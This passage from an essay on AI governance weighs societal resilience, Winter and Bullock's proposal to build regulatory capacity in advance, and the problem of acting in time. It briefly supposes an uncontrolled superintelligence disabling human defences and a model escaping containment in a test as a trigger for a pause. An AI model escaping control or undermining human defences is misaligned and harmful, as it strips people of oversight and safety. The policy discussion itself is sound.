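Some measures are worthwhile whichever side is right about the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is more resilient, as is a power company that quickly repairs flaws in its software.

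Suppose a programme of this kind costs $1 billion a year and prevents $1.5 billion of damage by ordinary criminals. It pays for itself even if AI adds no danger, and any protection against AI is a bonus. Officials can therefore justify it without estimating the probability that AI adds danger. They also don't have to restrain a developer, so Mill's objection to coercion hardly arises. He thought a government could not have too much of the kind of activity that "aids and stimulates" people's own efforts. Supporters of stricter rules can agree, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder.

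Resilience suits the accumulative dangers particularly well, because it reduces the fragility that lets many small harms turn into a collapse. It is much less useful against the decisive dangers, because nobody can recover from extinction, and paper records would not help a hospital if an uncontrolled superintelligence set out to disable every human defence.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding whether to. They reject leaving AI to the market, because companies under competitive pressure invest too little in protecting outsiders. They also reject the precautionary principle, partly because strict rules could drive development abroad and partly because a principle that starts from uncertainty gives little guidance about what to regulate. Good institutions take years to build, so Winter and Bullock want governments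 to start now. Their proposals include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, channels for sharing information with allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release.

This resembles the value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher described, except that the government has to invest to keep its options open. A state that wants to be able to stop a dangerous model next year needs people who can recognise one, and training them takes time. Most of the measures also satisfy Mill's principle, for the same reason that his registers and his central body with a right to know do.

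Winter and Bullock still rely on some judgments about probability. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, which a worried expert would deny. They also argue that the stakes are so high that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, is worth doing. That argument alone would justify a moratorium as easily as a reporting rule. Their proposal stays moderate because they also claim it would impose only negligible burdens on companies, which is more believable for whistleblower protection than for compulsory testing.

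Timing is a more serious difficulty. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei wrote that policies which preserve options "are not enough", though they had long seemed the most possible. An option helps only if somebody uses it in time. Officials who have collected reports and built a testing centre may still disagree about whether a worrying result is serious enough to act on. Legislators can reduce that risk by specifying in advance which findings, such as a model escaping its containment in a realistic test, would trigger a temporary stop. They would then have to debate the threshold before they knew whose model would cross it.
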